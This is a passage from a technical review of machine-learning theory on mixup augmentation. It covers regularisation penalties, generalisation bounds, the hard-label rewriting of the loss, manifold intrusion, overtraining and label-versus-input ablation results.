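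Mixup's average target prevents this. With two balanced classes and α = 1, a network that matches the average target assigns 0.875 to the correct class, so v is 0.109, over a hundred times larger. Carratino and colleagues argue that softened targets therefore keep the Jacobian penalty active on easy examples, and suggest that this may be why blending inputs without blending targets does poorly.

The argument needs a small correction, because only part of the Jacobian penalty vanishes for confident predictions. As v shrinks, the term that limits steepness, ½vs²f′², vanishes, but the reward for steepness, −c f′, remains. The slope that minimises the penalty, c/(v s²), therefore gets ever steeper, which makes the soft targets more important. But this argument rests on a formula, and Carratino and colleagues ran no experiment that softened the targets of easy examples alone.

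### Whether the approximation holds

Taylor expansions are reliable for small disturbances, but mixup's disturbances are large. At α = 1, the standard deviation of the input noise is about 43% of that of the shrunken data. Carratino and colleagues concede that their formula is a good approximation only for small noise, but add that earlier work on dropout found similar expansions accurate even for large disturbances, provided that a linear layer follows.

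They also tested the approximate loss by training LeNet on CIFAR-10 with it instead of mixup. The training loss, test loss and test accuracy closely followed those of real mixup, and the network's predictions were also less confident than after standard training. In another comparison, networks trained with mixup had lower penalties than networks trained in the standard way or on the shrunken data alone. They did not have the lowest loss on the shrunken data, which would be expected if mixup trades some fit for smaller penalties.

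But the approximate loss in the LeNet experiment left out the curvature penalty. Carratino and colleagues dropped it because it isn't convex and made training numerically unstable, and they cite earlier work on dropout that discusses doing the same. The experiment therefore supports only the formula without that penalty. If this formula reproduces mixup on LeNet, curvature probably matters little there, but it may still matter in a ResNet.

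The problem is harder to judge for modern networks. A network of ReLU units consists of linear pieces, so its second derivative is zero almost everywhere and the curvature penalty is formally zero. But the network still bends where the pieces meet. A blend of two photographs may lie many bends away from the point of expansion, and a formula that uses only the slope at that point doesn't account for them.

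### When mixup strengthens a weight penalty

*On the Generalization Effects of Linear Transformations in Data Augmentation* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) finds that mixup does regularise linear regression. This result differs from the cancellation above because it is for ridge regression, whose loss already includes a weight penalty.

Mixup multiplies the squared error by 2/3 at α = 1 but leaves the weight penalty unchanged. Dividing the whole loss by 2/3 shows that this is equivalent to ordinary ridge regression with a penalty 1.5 times as strong. In the straight-line example, a penalty of 0.1w² on the slope w reduces the fitted slope from 2 to 1.82, and adding mixup reduces it further, to 1.74. Without a weight penalty, mixup has nothing to strengthen, so the slope stays at 2.

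Wu and colleagues analyse a slightly different procedure, which keeps the original examples and adds one blended example, in models with more parameters than examples. They point out that a blend adds no new information in this setting because it combines inputs the model already has, whereas a rotated image can add some. The blend only shrinks the data relative to the weight penalty.

They also state a theorem that this shrinkage brings the estimate closer to the truth when the dataset is large. This can't always be true, because if the true slope is 2 and the data contain no noise, a stronger penalty makes the estimate worse. Extra regularisation helps when the original penalty was too weak for the amount of noise. Someone who had already chosen the best penalty would have to lower it after adding mixup. In experiments on handwritten digits, Wu and colleagues found that mixing digits of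 the same class made the trained model less variable, which fits the view that mixup acts as a regulariser.

### From a penalty to a bound on the test loss

The penalties explain how mixup changes a model, but not why the changed model should do better on new data. In *How Does Mixup Help With Robustness and Generalization?*, Linjun Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2020) tried to explain why it should. They rewrite the mixup loss exactly, then expand it around the original examples with their hard targets. The result is the standard loss plus three terms that involve the model's gradient, the square of its gradient and its curvature. These terms are simpler than the penalties of Carratino and colleagues.

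For logistic regression, where the logit is wᵀx, they simplify further by dividing each blend by its mixing weight. With centred data, the three terms then reduce to one:

½ · (average of p(1 − p)) · E[(1 − λ)²/λ²] · wᵀΣ_xx w

The factor wᵀΣ_xx w is the variance of the model's logits over the training set. Ridge regression penalises all weights equally, whereas this penalty is heavy in directions where the data vary a lot and zero in directions where they don't vary at all. Linjun Zhang and colleagues call the penalty data-dependent for this reason.

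Their bound uses Rademacher complexity, which *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity* (2025) describes as the ability of a class of functions to correlate with random signs. Assign each of n inputs a sign s_i, +1 or −1, by tossing a coin. Then find the function in the class that matches the signs best. The complexity is the average quality of the best match:

Rad = E_s [ sup_f (1/n) Σ_i s_i f(x_i) ]

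where sup_f denotes the best value that functions f in the class can reach. A class with only one function has complexity 0, because coin tosses agree and disagree with it equally often. A class with outputs between −1 and 1 that can match every pattern of signs has complexity 1. *Stability, Complexity and Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (2025) gives the same intuition in terms of fitting random labels, which large networks do very well. If the complexity is low, the class can't fit pure noise, so a low training loss is unlikely to be luck.

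For linear functions the calculation is short. If the variance of the logits is at most r, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

Rad ≤ √(r · rank(Σ_xx)/n)

where the rank is the number of independent directions in which the data vary. Linjun Zhang and colleagues prove a bound of this form for all models whose data-dependent penalty stays below a fixed budget b. The square root of r becomes the larger of (b/ρ)^(1/4) and (b/ρ)^(1/2). The constant ρ comes from an assumption that the average of p(1 − p) can't be too small compared with the spread of the logits. They need it because an overconfident model could otherwise keep the penalty low by making p(1 − p) tiny. With high probability, the expected loss on new data is then at most the training loss plus a multiple of this complexity, plus a term that shrinks like 1/√n.

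The same method gives a bound for ridge regression that uses the number of input dimensions instead of the rank. If CIFAR photographs, which have 3,072 numbers each, varied in only 30 directions, mixup's bound would be about ten times smaller. But the rank counts every direction with any variation, however faint, so a little independent noise in each pixel is enough to raise it to 3,072. Oh and Yun (2023) object in *Provable Benefit of Mixup for Finding Optimal Decision Boundaries* that the advantage stands out only when the intrinsic dimension of the data is small.

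A more basic problem is that the penalty's coefficient is infinite at the usual mixup settings for CIFAR and ImageNet, where α is 1 or less. The coefficient depends on the average of (1 − λ)²/λ², where λ follows the Beta(α + 1, α) distribution of the rewritten loss. This average is (α + 1)/(α − 1) when α is above 1 and infinite otherwise, because the rewriting divides by a mixing weight that can be close to zero. The expansion before the division avoids the problem, with a coefficient of 1/6 on the squared gradient at α = 1. But the bound relies on the simplified penalty, so it describes the effect of a penalty of this form more accurately than it describes ordinary mixup.

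The class of models is narrow too. Linjun Zhang and colleagues cover generalised linear models, the family that includes logistic regression, and two-layer ReLU networks with squared error. For the networks, their analysis applies only when mixup blends the hidden units instead of the inputs, which again amounts to fitting a linear model, this time to the hidden units. All their bounds assume bounded inputs, targets and parameters. To support their approximation, they trained a logistic regression and a two-layer ReLU network on "two moons", a toy dataset of two interlocking crescents. The approximate loss stayed close to the real one, but this two-dimensional dataset is an easy test.

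### The same penalties for CutMix

*A Unified Analysis of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation* (Park, Yun and Chun, 2022) extends this expansion to CutMix and other methods that combine two images with a mask. The penalties keep the same form, and only the weights on pairs of pixels change. Mixup gives every pair the same weight, (1 − λ)², while CutMix gives more weight to pairs of nearby pixels, because a pasted rectangle usually covers both or neither.

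CutMix should therefore do better than mixup when short-range relations between pixels matter most, and worse when they matter less. Park and colleagues trained networks on 100 ImageNet classes, with images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. When the crops kept 80–100% of each photograph, which makes the objects small, CutMix reached 64.4% accuracy and mixup 58.3%. When they kept only 25–40%, mixup reached 67.7% and CutMix 67.0%. The ranking reversed as predicted, but 0.7 points is a small margin, and cropping changes more than the distance between relevant pixels.

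The generalisation bound is less useful here than the penalties. Park and colleagues prove one for generalised linear models, but it has the same form for every mask, so it can't predict which method will work best. It also doesn't predict how much mixup will help. In their CIFAR-100 experiments, mixup raised the accuracy of a PreAct ResNet-18 from 76.7% to 77.2%, a far smaller gain than the 4.5 points in the original mixup paper. With a 56-layer ResNet, accuracy fell from 73.2% to 73.1%. They also note that their measurements of how CutMix and mixup change a trained network's gradients are not a claim about accuracy.

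### How many examples mixup needs

Without using a Taylor expansion, Oh and Yun study how many examples logistic regression needs to find the best boundary between two classes. The two classes have Gaussian inputs with means μ and −μ and the same covariance matrix Σ/κ. A larger κ makes the classes tighter and easier to separate. The best boundary is perpendicular to Σ⁻¹μ, so Oh and Yun measure success by how closely the direction of the trained weights matches that of Σ⁻¹μ.

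With standard training, the number of examples needed grows at least exponentially with κ, while with mixup a number proportional to κ² is enough. Standard training needs more examples on easier data because, when the classes are far apart, many boundaries separate the training set perfectly and no examples lie near the best one to distinguish it from the others. Mixup places blended examples in the empty space between the classes.

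The proof uses the mixed labels directly. In standard training on well-separated data, larger weights keep lowering the loss, and the best weights grow in proportion to κ. A blend with target 0.5 has the loss ½ log(1 + e^z) + ½ log(1 + e^(−z)) for a logit z, which increases as z moves away from zero in either direction. Such blends keep the size of the weights independent of κ, which is why training with them needs fewer examples.

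Chidambaram et al. proved that mixup and standard training find the same classifier for many linear models. Oh and Yun explain that this earlier result concerns models with far more parameters than examples and a different data distribution, while theirs concerns models with fewer parameters than examples. The theorems don't conflict, but they show how much mixup's effect depends on the setting.

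An exponential saving in examples can also improve accuracy very little. Suppose the means are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), Σ has 2 and 0.5 on its diagonal, and κ = 9. Without enough examples, standard training ends up with a boundary roughly perpendicular to μ. A perpendicular boundary misclassifies about 74 inputs in a million, and the best boundary misclassifies about 1. Both classifiers are nearly perfect, which ImageNet networks are not.

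In the same setting, CutMix-style masking needs even fewer examples, and the number doesn't grow with κ, but masking converges to the wrong boundary when κ is large. Oh and Yun say that this may not carry over to real photographs, where CutMix works well. The same caution applies to their result for mixup.

### Bounds and test error

Newer work extends the bounds without removing these difficulties. *Improving Mixup Calibration with Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) uses the Rademacher complexity of neural networks to bound the gap between training loss and expected loss on blended examples under worst-case disturbances. Part of the proof covers the possible disturbances with a grid, and the logarithm of the grid's size grows in proportion to the number of input dimensions. *Geometric Regularization for Long-Tailed Semi-Supervised Learning via Gaussian Feature Bridges*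 (2026) argues that its mixup variant, BridgeMix, never increases the complexity and usually reduces it. Its bound on the loss for real data includes an extra term for the difference between the real and mixed distributions. More aggressive mixing may lower the complexity but raise that term, so the bound alone doesn't establish a net benefit. In *Mixup Regularization* (2025), El-Laham, Dalmasso and colleagues introduce a probabilistic framework that includes mixup as a special case, but leave the theory of its generalisation to future work.

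An upper bound can also fall while the test error rises, since it only limits how large the error can get. *Overtraining with Mixup May Hurt Generalization* shows that mixup's benefit can depend on the length of training, which the bounds leave out. With mixup, the test error first fell and then rose as training continued, and the effect was stronger on smaller datasets.

The paper explains this with a least-squares model fitted to random features of the inputs. Averaging two targets gives the correct target for the averaged input only if the true function is linear. Otherwise the blended target is slightly wrong, and the error acts like label noise that depends on the data. The model learns the clean pattern early in training and later fits the noise that mixup created.

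## The same training loss written without soft labels

Ferenc Huszár's blog post *mixup: Data-Dependent Data Augmentation* (2017) shows in a few lines of algebra that mixup's training loss can be rewritten with only hard targets without changing its value for any model. If mixup doesn't need soft targets, its resemblance to label smoothing and distillation might only reflect how the loss is written.

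### The derivation

The cross-entropy is linear in the target:

H(λy₁ + (1 − λ)y₂, p) = λ H(y₁, p) + (1 − λ) H(y₂, p)

The loss on a picture that is 70% car and 30% truck is therefore 0.7 times the loss for the hard target "car" plus 0.3 times the loss for the hard target "truck", both computed on that same picture.

Over the whole training set, the two terms have the same average, because swapping the two examples, as in the label-smoothing proof, turns one into the other. The mixup loss is then

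E [ 2λ H(y₁, p(λx₁ + (1 − λ)x₂)) ], with λ from Beta(α, α)

The factor 2λ gives more weight to blends in which the first example has a larger share. Drawing those blends more often has the same effect. Multiplying the Beta(α, α) density by λ gives a density proportional to λ^α (1 − λ)^(α−1), which belongs to Beta(α+1, α). So

mixup loss = E [ H(y₁, p(λx₁ + (1 − λ)x₂)) ], with λ from Beta(α+1, α)

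The label y₂ no longer appears. The second image now only alters the first one's pixels, as cropping or rotation would, and the first image keeps its label. Huszár had found the blended labels the "weirdest thing" about mixup, and he liked this version because it looks like ordinary data augmentation. The code needs three changes: it ignores the second batch's labels, draws λ from Beta(α+1, α), and uses the first label unmixed. (His final formula has the two parameters in the wrong order, which would give the second image the larger average share, but his code has them right.) He also pointed out that the second image no longer needs a label, so it could come from an unlabelled dataset.

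Another way to get the same loss is to draw λ and blend the images as in ordinary mixup, then choose one label at random, the first with probability λ and the second with probability 1 − λ. At α = 1, the chosen label belongs to the fainter image a quarter of the time, because the weight of the chosen label's image follows Beta(2, 1), whose density 2x has an area of 1/4 between 0 and 1/2. This equals the ε of 0.25 in mixup's average target. The two numbers agree at every α because the fainter image's label is chosen with a probability equal to that image's share of the blend, and ε is the average of that share.

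### Whether soft labels are then unnecessary

The rewritten loss suggests an argument against every label-based explanation of mixup:

1. For every model, mixup's expected loss equals that of a procedure that uses only hard labels.
2. Two procedures with the same expected loss produce equally good models.
3. So mixup's benefits don't depend on soft labels.

The hard labels are random. A picture that is 70% car and 30% truck gets the label "car" in 70% of draws and "truck" in the rest. No network can match both labels, so its best answer is 0.7 for car and 0.3 for truck, which is the soft target. With standard training, a network can push its loss on hard targets towards zero. But *Over-training with Mixup May Hurt Generalization* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) proves that at α = 1, with K balanced classes, the mixup loss can't fall below (K − 1)/(2K), or 0.45 for ten classes. The same limit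 applies to the hard-label version because its loss is the same.

The argument would also imply that label smoothing and distillation don't depend on soft labels, which is wrong because soft labels are all that separates them from standard training. Both methods' losses can be written with hard labels too. Label smoothing with ε = 0.1 has the same expected loss as standard training in which a random class replaces the label 10% of the time. Distillation on the teacher's probabilities has the same expected loss as training on hard labels drawn from those probabilities.

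In the hard-label version of mixup, the information about proportions moves into the distribution of λ. Archambault, Mao and colleagues (2019), in *MixUp as Directional Adversarial Training*, make this precise. They prove the identity for any distribution of λ, and also work backwards from any label-keeping procedure to the soft targets that would give the same loss. If λ comes from a Beta(a, b) distribution and the first label stays, the equivalent soft target has odds of

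(λ / (1 − λ))^(a − b)

in favour of the first label. For mixup, a − b = 1, so the odds match the proportions in the picture. Suppose someone keeps the first label but draws λ from the usual symmetric Beta(α, α). Then a − b = 0, and the network learns to answer 50–50 for every blend of two classes, whether the picture is 95% car or 55% car. Any experiment on input-only mixing therefore depends on how it chooses λ and which label it keeps.

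Archambault and colleagues also searched for a better exponent than 1. Their best setting on CIFAR-100 was Beta(1.4, 0.7), which gives an exponent of 0.7, so a 70–30 blend gets a target of about 0.64 and 0.36. Its error was 21.86%, against 21.94% for the best ordinary mixup they found. The gain is tiny even with 100 runs of each, so mixup's proportional targets seem close to the best of this kind, though the search was informal.

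The second premise, that equal expected losses produce equally good models, is also doubtful. Networks learn from random samples of the loss, and the hard-label samples are noisier. If a network already gives car a probability of 0.7 on the 70–30 blend, the soft target produces zero gradient on its logits. With random hard labels, 70% of draws push the car logit up with strength 0.3, and 30% push it down with strength 0.7. These pushes cancel on average, but every draw still produces one. *Data Interpolating Prediction* (Shimada, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2019) compares both versions on CIFAR-100. A PreAct ResNet-18 misclassified 22.0% of test images when trained with mixed labels and 23.3% when each blend kept the label of one source image.

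Archambault and colleagues prove that the two losses converge as the number of sampled pairs grows, so they argue that the solutions should be nearly the same. They admit that a rigorous case would need sharper theorems. They also noticed avoidable randomness in the original mixup code, which draws a single λ for a whole batch and shuffles the batch to find partners. Their code draws a new λ for every pair, but they didn't measure how much this helps.

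The first premise holds only if the loss is linear in the target. Squared error isn't, but the expected gradients still stay the same, because the random hard labels only add λ(1 − λ)‖y₁ − y₂‖² to the expected loss on each blend, and this amount doesn't depend on the model. With absolute error, the two procedures can favour different predictions. If the two targets are 1 and 0 and λ is 0.7, the best prediction is 0.7 with the soft target but 1 with the random hard targets.

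The training loss can be written without soft labels, but a network trained on the hard-label version still has to learn the mixing proportions. The identity counts more strongly against the idea that mixup contains a definite amount of label smoothing, because three exact descriptions of the same loss give different values of ε. At α = 1, the two earlier ways of grouping the virtual samples gave 0.25 and 0.5, while the hard-label version gives 0 because the average target of every example is its own hard label.

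### Blending as part of the predictor

*A Survey on Mixup Augmentations and Beyond* distinguishes two views of mixup, as data augmentation and as regularisation.

 This 2024 survey credits the distinction to Liang and colleagues, and the hard-label version fits the first view. Shimada and colleagues propose another reading, in which the blending belongs to the model instead of the data. If h is the network, their predictor is

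f(x) = E [ h(λx + (1 − λ)x′) ]

where the average runs over random training images x′ and mixing weights λ from Beta(α+1, α). To classify a photograph, the program blends it with random training images 500 times and averages the network's outputs. They call this data interpolating prediction, or DIP.

Ordinary mixup trains a network on blended images and tests it on clean ones, whereas DIP uses blends for both. The test-time correction of Carratino and colleagues serves a similar purpose with far less computation, since it blends each test image once, with the mean training image.

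The full average would take too much computation during training, so DIP averages the outputs for S random blends of each example. Cross-entropy is convex in the logits, so the loss of an average output is at most the average of the separate losses. With S = 1, the training loss is exactly mixup's loss in its hard-label form, which is an upper bound on the loss of f. A larger S tightens the bound.

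This reading has its own generalisation bound. For centred data, averaging over blends multiplies a standard upper bound on the Rademacher complexity by the square root of (α + 1)/(2α + 1). At α = 1 the factor is about 0.82, a modest reduction.

On CIFAR-100, DIP with S = 1 and mixed labels had an error of 25.5% with VGG16, against 26.6% for ordinary mixup, and 22.0% against 22.6% with PreAct ResNet-18. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the error by 0.1 percentage points or less. All these figures are averages of three runs. DIP required 500 passes through the network for each test image.

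Tightening the bound helped only up to a point. With kept labels and α = 1, two blends per example gave a lower test error than one for both networks on both datasets, but four were worse than two. Shimada and colleagues suggest that random variation in the loss acts as a regulariser, so removing too much of it hurts performance. But increasing the number of blends, S, also changes the expected loss, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of that variation.

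### The best prediction at each input

Whichever way one writes the loss, the best prediction at a given input is the same. It is the conditional mixup target, the average target of all the virtual samples that land on that input:

q*(x) = E [ ỹ | x̃ = x ]

Cross-entropy is linear in the target, so the average loss over those samples is H(q*(x), p(x)), which is smallest when p(x) = q*(x). In the hard-label version, the probability of each label given the picture is also q*(x).

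Suppose the training set is three points on a line, 0, 1 and 2, with classes A, B and A, and λ is always 1/2. Nine ordered pairs are equally likely:

| Pair | Ordered pairs | Lands on | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 1 | 0 | A |
| 0 and 1 | 2 | 0.5 | half A, half B |
| 0 and 2 | 2 | 1 | A |
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 | B |
| 1 and 2 | 2 | 1.5 | half A, half B |
| 2 and 2 | 1 | 2 | A |

Three pairs give a mixed input at point 1, and two of them have the target A. The conditional mixup target there is two-thirds A, so the model that minimises the mixup loss misclassifies this training point, whose label is B. Label smoothing with ε = 0.25 would give it a target of 0.875 for B. Blending inputs can therefore give the wrong class the highest target probability, which uniform label smoothing cannot do for any ε below 1.

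Chidambaram et al. trained a small two-layer network on these three points with λ drawn from Beta(α, α). At α = 1 the network gave point 1 a probability of 0.156 for class A, which classifies it correctly. The probability rose to 0.603 at α = 32 and 0.650 at α = 128, close to the two-thirds given in the table for λ = 1/2. They also constructed datasets on which mixup fails at α = 1.

If λ is continuous, a blend of 0 and 2 almost never lands exactly on 1, whereas pairing 1 with itself always does. A function that jumps to B at exactly 1 could therefore minimise the mixup loss and still fit every training point, and Chidambaram et al. prove that this is possible for any finite dataset. Neural networks are continuous, so they can't make such a jump, and the labels of nearby blends also affect their output at 1. For continuous functions, the theorem requires that no training example lie on a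 line segment between an example of another class and any other training example. If that holds, the best mixup model classifies every training example correctly with full confidence.

The conditional target also suggests why mixup can help. If every segment through an input has one end in class A, and the input is always nearer to that end, the best mixup model assigns it to A. The boundary can then stay far from both classes even where they curve. On a well-separated version of the two-moons dataset, Chidambaram et al. found that standard training produced a nearly straight boundary, while the mixup boundary followed the crescents.

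Huszár calculated the test loss of a perfectly trained mixup model when the classes are balanced. Its excess loss is the divergence between real and blended images within each class, averaged over the classes, minus the divergence between real and blended images overall. The excess is zero whenever the blends give the right class probabilities for every real image, so blends may do no harm even if they look nothing like real images.

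### Collisions with real data

In *MixUp as Locally Linear Out-Of-Manifold Regularization*, Hongyu Guo, Mao and Zhang (2018) call such misleading blends manifold intrusion. The manifold is the set of all valid inputs, such as all pictures of digits. In their example, an even blend of a handwritten 1 and a handwritten 5 looks like an 8, but mixup labels it half 1 and half 5. If the blend coincides with a real 8, no classifier can satisfy both labels. They argue that the network then underfits, and that tuning α by trial and error is a search for blends that avoid these conflicts.

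In their experiments, mixup with the default α raised the error on four of eight benchmarks. With only a fifth of the training images, the error rose from 7.7% to 7.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 28.5% to 29.4% on CIFAR-100. It rose from 0.52% to 0.57% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and from 53.0% to 54.9% on ImageNet with small crops. These increases fit the collision theory but also fit plain over-regularisation.

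Their remedy, AdaMixUp, trains one extra network to choose the mixing weights and another to recognise blends that could pass for real data. It beat mixup on all eight benchmarks. Removing the second network raised the CIFAR-100 error from 21.0% to 24.8%. This suggests that collisions matter, but that network also supplies the signal for choosing the weights, so removing it may have led to poor weights for reasons unrelated to collisions. On both CIFAR datasets, AdaMixUp chose nearly even blends, with weights around 0.5, which is surprising if collisions are the main danger of a large α.

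Chidambaram et al. looked for collisions directly. They trained a ResNet-18 on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with α as high as 1,024, at which almost every blend is a midpoint. Its accuracy on the original training images stayed within 1% of standard training. The smallest distance they measured between a blend and a training image of a third class was 11.4 on MNIST, 17.7 on CIFAR-10 and 12.9 on CIFAR-100, far more than a flexible network needs to give the two images different labels. Test images were slightly farther away.

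Exact collisions are therefore unlikely to explain mixup's failures on these benchmarks. Looser collisions might, because two images can be far apart in pixels and still look alike to a network, as the false 8 looks like an 8 to a person. The measurement also leaves out blends that resemble another image from one of the two blended classes.

It is unclear how a network can learn the original images from midpoints alone. With random pairing, each pass through the data includes, on average, only one unblended example. Chidambaram et al. prove that the midpoints of six or more points drawn from a continuous distribution almost always determine those points. The midpoints therefore contain enough information to recover the originals, but the theorem doesn't explain why ordinary training learns them so quickly.

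*Preventing Manifold Intrusion with Locality* (2022) adds that virtual samples can conflict with one another as well as with real data, and proposes blending only nearby examples. In the three-point example, points 0 and 2 would no longer be blended, so point 1 would keep its correct label.

### Training for too long

A blend's label can also be wrong without a collision. This is the label noise that Liu and colleagues blame for the rise in test error under long training. They suppose that every input, blended or not, has true class probabilities f_k(x), and they compare mixup's label with the true label of the blend:

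P(the labels disagree) ≥ ½ max_k | f_k(x̃) − [λ f_k(x₁) + (1 − λ) f_k(x₂)] |

The bound holds if both labels are drawn at random from their probabilities, as in the hard-label version of mixup. But Liu and colleagues define each label as the most probable class, and under that definition the bound can fail. For example, if the true probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1 and mixup's are 0.6 and 0.4, the first class is the most probable in both, so the labels never disagree.

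A more basic objection to calling this label noise is that a double exposure of a car and a truck has no obvious true label. Hongyu Guo and colleagues explicitly leave the labels of such inputs undefined. The noise is well defined in regression, where a true function can have a value at every point, but the term applies only loosely to mixed photographs.

Liu and colleagues measured the harm from long training by training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for up to 1,600 epochs (passes through the data), without cropping or flipping the images. With mixup, test accuracy began to fall after about 200 epochs and kept falling, while standard training showed no decline. Mixup remained more accurate than standard training for roughly the first 400 epochs.

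| Training data | Network | Longest run | Cropping and flipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, all and 30% | ResNet-18 | 1,600 epochs | no |
| CIFAR-100, all | ResNet-34 | 1,600 epochs | no |
| SVHN, all and 30% | ResNet-18 | 1,000 epochs | no |
| CIFAR-10, 10% | ResNet-18 | 7,000 epochs | yes |
| CIFAR-100, 10% | ResNet-34 | 7,000 epochs | yes |

Test error with mixup was U-shaped in all of these settings. On the full SVHN dataset, standard training also got worse, so mixup can't be the only cause there. Cropping and flipping greatly delayed the turning point, even with only a tenth of the data. Typical CIFAR experiments use both and stop early (Shimada and colleagues trained for 200 epochs), so most people who use mixup would probably never see this rise in test error.

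In the least-squares model behind their explanation, the error in one direction of the parameters after time t is

e_t = e_0 exp(−ημt) + s (1 − exp(−ημt))

where e_0 is the initial error, s is the shift that the wrong labels cause, η is the learning rate and μ measures how much the data vary in that direction. The first term shrinks with training and the second grows. With e_0 = −1 and s = 0.3, the error passes through zero and ends at 0.3. With e_0 = 1, it falls steadily to 0.3 and there is no U. The theorem in the paper squares the two terms separately and adds them, which always gives a U-shaped curve, but that curve is an upper bound on the error and the error itself need not follow it.

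Several experiments support the account anyway. In a small regression problem with 20 training examples, the test loss started rising earlier when λ was fixed at 1/2, where the labels are most wrong, than when λ was drawn uniformly. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, switching from mixup to standard training at the right time prevented the decline. Switching too early lost some of mixup's benefit, and switching too late didn't repair the damage. After the switch, the gradient dropped to zero almost immediately because the network already fitted the original images.

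The U-shape also appeared with squared error, so it isn't specific to cross-entropy. RegMixup, a variant that adds the mixup loss to the standard loss, delayed but didn't prevent the decline when the mixup term had a weight of 0.1. With a weight of 2, it behaved almost exactly like mixup.

None of these experiments corrects the labels while keeping the blended images unchanged, so they can't show whether the wrong labels or the blended images cause the decline. The decline also depends on the test images. With long training, accuracy fell on two newer sets of CIFAR-10 test photographs, as it did on the original set, but kept improving on test images with heavy added noise.

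## Experiments that separate mixing labels from mixing inputs

The mixup paper contains the most direct test of whether the benefit comes from the labels, the images or the link between them. Zhang and colleagues ran an ablation, which changes one part of a method at a time, using a PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Some variants only blended the images, some only softened the labels, and others did both but smoothed the labels by a fixed amount that did not depend on λ.

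### The original ablation

Weight decay complicates the comparison because mixup works best with a small value and standard training with a larger one. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained every variant with a weight decay of 0.0001 and again with 0.0005. Each run lasted 200 epochs, and they recorded the median test error of the last ten epochs.

| Training method | Error, light decay | Error, heavy decay | Gain over standard training, best against best |
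|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 5.53% | 5.18% | – |
| Label smoothing, ε = 0.05 | 5.25% | 5.02% | 0.16 |
| Input-only mixing, random pairs | 5.17% | 5.72% | 0.01 |
| Input mixing plus independent label smoothing, ε = 0.2 | 4.98% | 5.06% | 0.20 |
| Mixup, α = 1 | 4.24% | 4.68% | 0.94 |

With the better weight decay for each method, mixup lowers the error by 5.18 − 4.24 = 0.94 percentage points. Blended images with independently smoothed labels lower it by 5.18 − 4.98 = 0.20 points, about a fifth as much. The smoothed labels are soft targets too, but they contain nothing about the second image or its share of the blend. The other 0.74 points of mixup's improvement seem to depend on that information. If anything, the comparison favours the combination of blended images and smoothed labels, because the table shows its best result from the four values of ε that Zhang and colleagues tried.

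The fraction of mixup's gain that the combination recovers depends on the weight decay. With the light setting for every method, it recovers 0.55 of mixup's 1.29-point gain, or 43%. With the heavy setting, it recovers 0.12 of 0.50 points, or 24%.

The smaller differences in the table don't reliably rank the methods. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so 0.20 points is 20 images, and the sampling error of a 5% error rate is about 0.2 points. Taking the median over ten epochs evens out fluctuations within a run but not differences between runs. Adding a little random noise to the pixels reduced the error by 0.14 points, almost as much as label smoothing did. Mixup's lead of 0.74 points over the next-best label variant is much less likely to be due to chance.

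### Which label input-only mixing keeps

The poor result for input-only mixing is compatible with the hard-label form of the mixup loss, which also blends the images and gives each blend one hard label, because the two procedures choose that label differently. The ablation always keeps the label of the image with the larger share, whereas the hard-label form (with λ from Beta(α+1, α)) keeps the fainter image's label a quarter of the time at α = 1. Although these labels look like mistakes, the network learns from them that the fainter image is there and how faint it is.

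Archambault and colleagues define a general scheme, Untied MixUp, in which the first label gets a weight γ(λ), where γ can be any function with values between 0 and 1. Mixup uses γ(λ) = λ. The ablation uses a step function that is 0 when λ is below 1/2 and 1 when it is above. For an image that is 55% car and 45% truck, mixup's target for car is 0.55 and the ablation's is 1. If the car's share falls to 45%, mixup's target for car drops by 0.1, while the ablation's drops from 1 to 0.

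The ablation trains the network to change its prediction abruptly halfway between two images, whereas mixup trains it to change gradually. Using hard labels also removes the positive lower bound on the mixup loss, so a flexible enough network can push its loss towards zero, which again rewards extreme confidence. The 5.17% result is evidence against this particular target, but hard labels might still work with a better rule for choosing them.

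When both images come from the same class, the choice of label doesn't matter, because every rule labels a blend of two car images "car". Zhang and colleagues also tested this kind of input-only mixing, and the error was 5.23%, no better than standard training.

### Larger networks and other datasets

Wang and colleagues repeated the separation in 2023 with ResNets of 18 to 152 layers on four datasets, including Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. Their labels-only variant leaves each photograph unblended but gives it the target λy₁ + (1 − λ)y₂, where y₁ is its own label and y₂ is the label of a random partner. With λ at least 1/2 and α = 1, these targets average to label smoothing with ε = 0.25. Their inputs-only variant blends the two photographs but keeps only y₁, the label of the photograph with the larger share. The table shows the change in accuracy from standard training,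 in percentage points, averaged over the networks.

| Dataset | Mixup, α = 1 | Labels only | Inputs only | Same-class blends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | +1.53 | −0.21 | +0.64 | +0.08 |
| CIFAR-100 | +3.55 | +1.50 | +0.18 | −1.12 |
| SVHN | −0.40 | −0.06 | −1.12 | −0.78 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | −0.87 | −0.60 | −3.04 | −3.70 |

Whether mixup's blended inputs or its mixed labels matter more depends on the dataset. Blending only the inputs recovers about 40% of mixup's gain on CIFAR-10 and almost none on CIFAR-100, where mixing only the labels recovers about 40%. The appendix to *On the Pitfall of Mixup for Uncertainty Calibration* reports a similar split for DenseNet-121, which has a different architecture. Blending only the inputs gained 0.9 points on CIFAR-10, where mixup gained 1.6, and lost 0.6 points on CIFAR-100, where mixup gained 3.1. A theory that credits only the labels or only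 the images therefore has trouble explaining the results on one of the two datasets.

On SVHN and Tiny-ImageNet, mixup lowered the average accuracy, so there is no gain to attribute to mixing either the inputs or the labels. Mixing the labels still mattered, because mixing only the images lowered accuracy much more. Mixup beat inputs-only mixing in 17 of the 18 combinations of ResNet and dataset.

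All these networks used a low weight decay of 0.0001, which works well for mixup but hurts standard training, so mixup's gains are probably overstated. But the results agree well with the original 2017 ablation at the same weight decay. On CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues' ResNet-18 had an error of 5.5% with standard training and 4.2% with mixup, compared with 5.53% and 4.24% in the original ablation.

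They also found a way to train on blended images with hard labels that keeps much of the gain. The program blends a car and a truck twice, say at 80–20 and 20–80, and runs the network on both pictures. If the logits f change linearly between the two images, simple algebra recovers the logits for the car alone:

f(car) = [f(80% car) − 0.25 · f(20% car)] / 0.75

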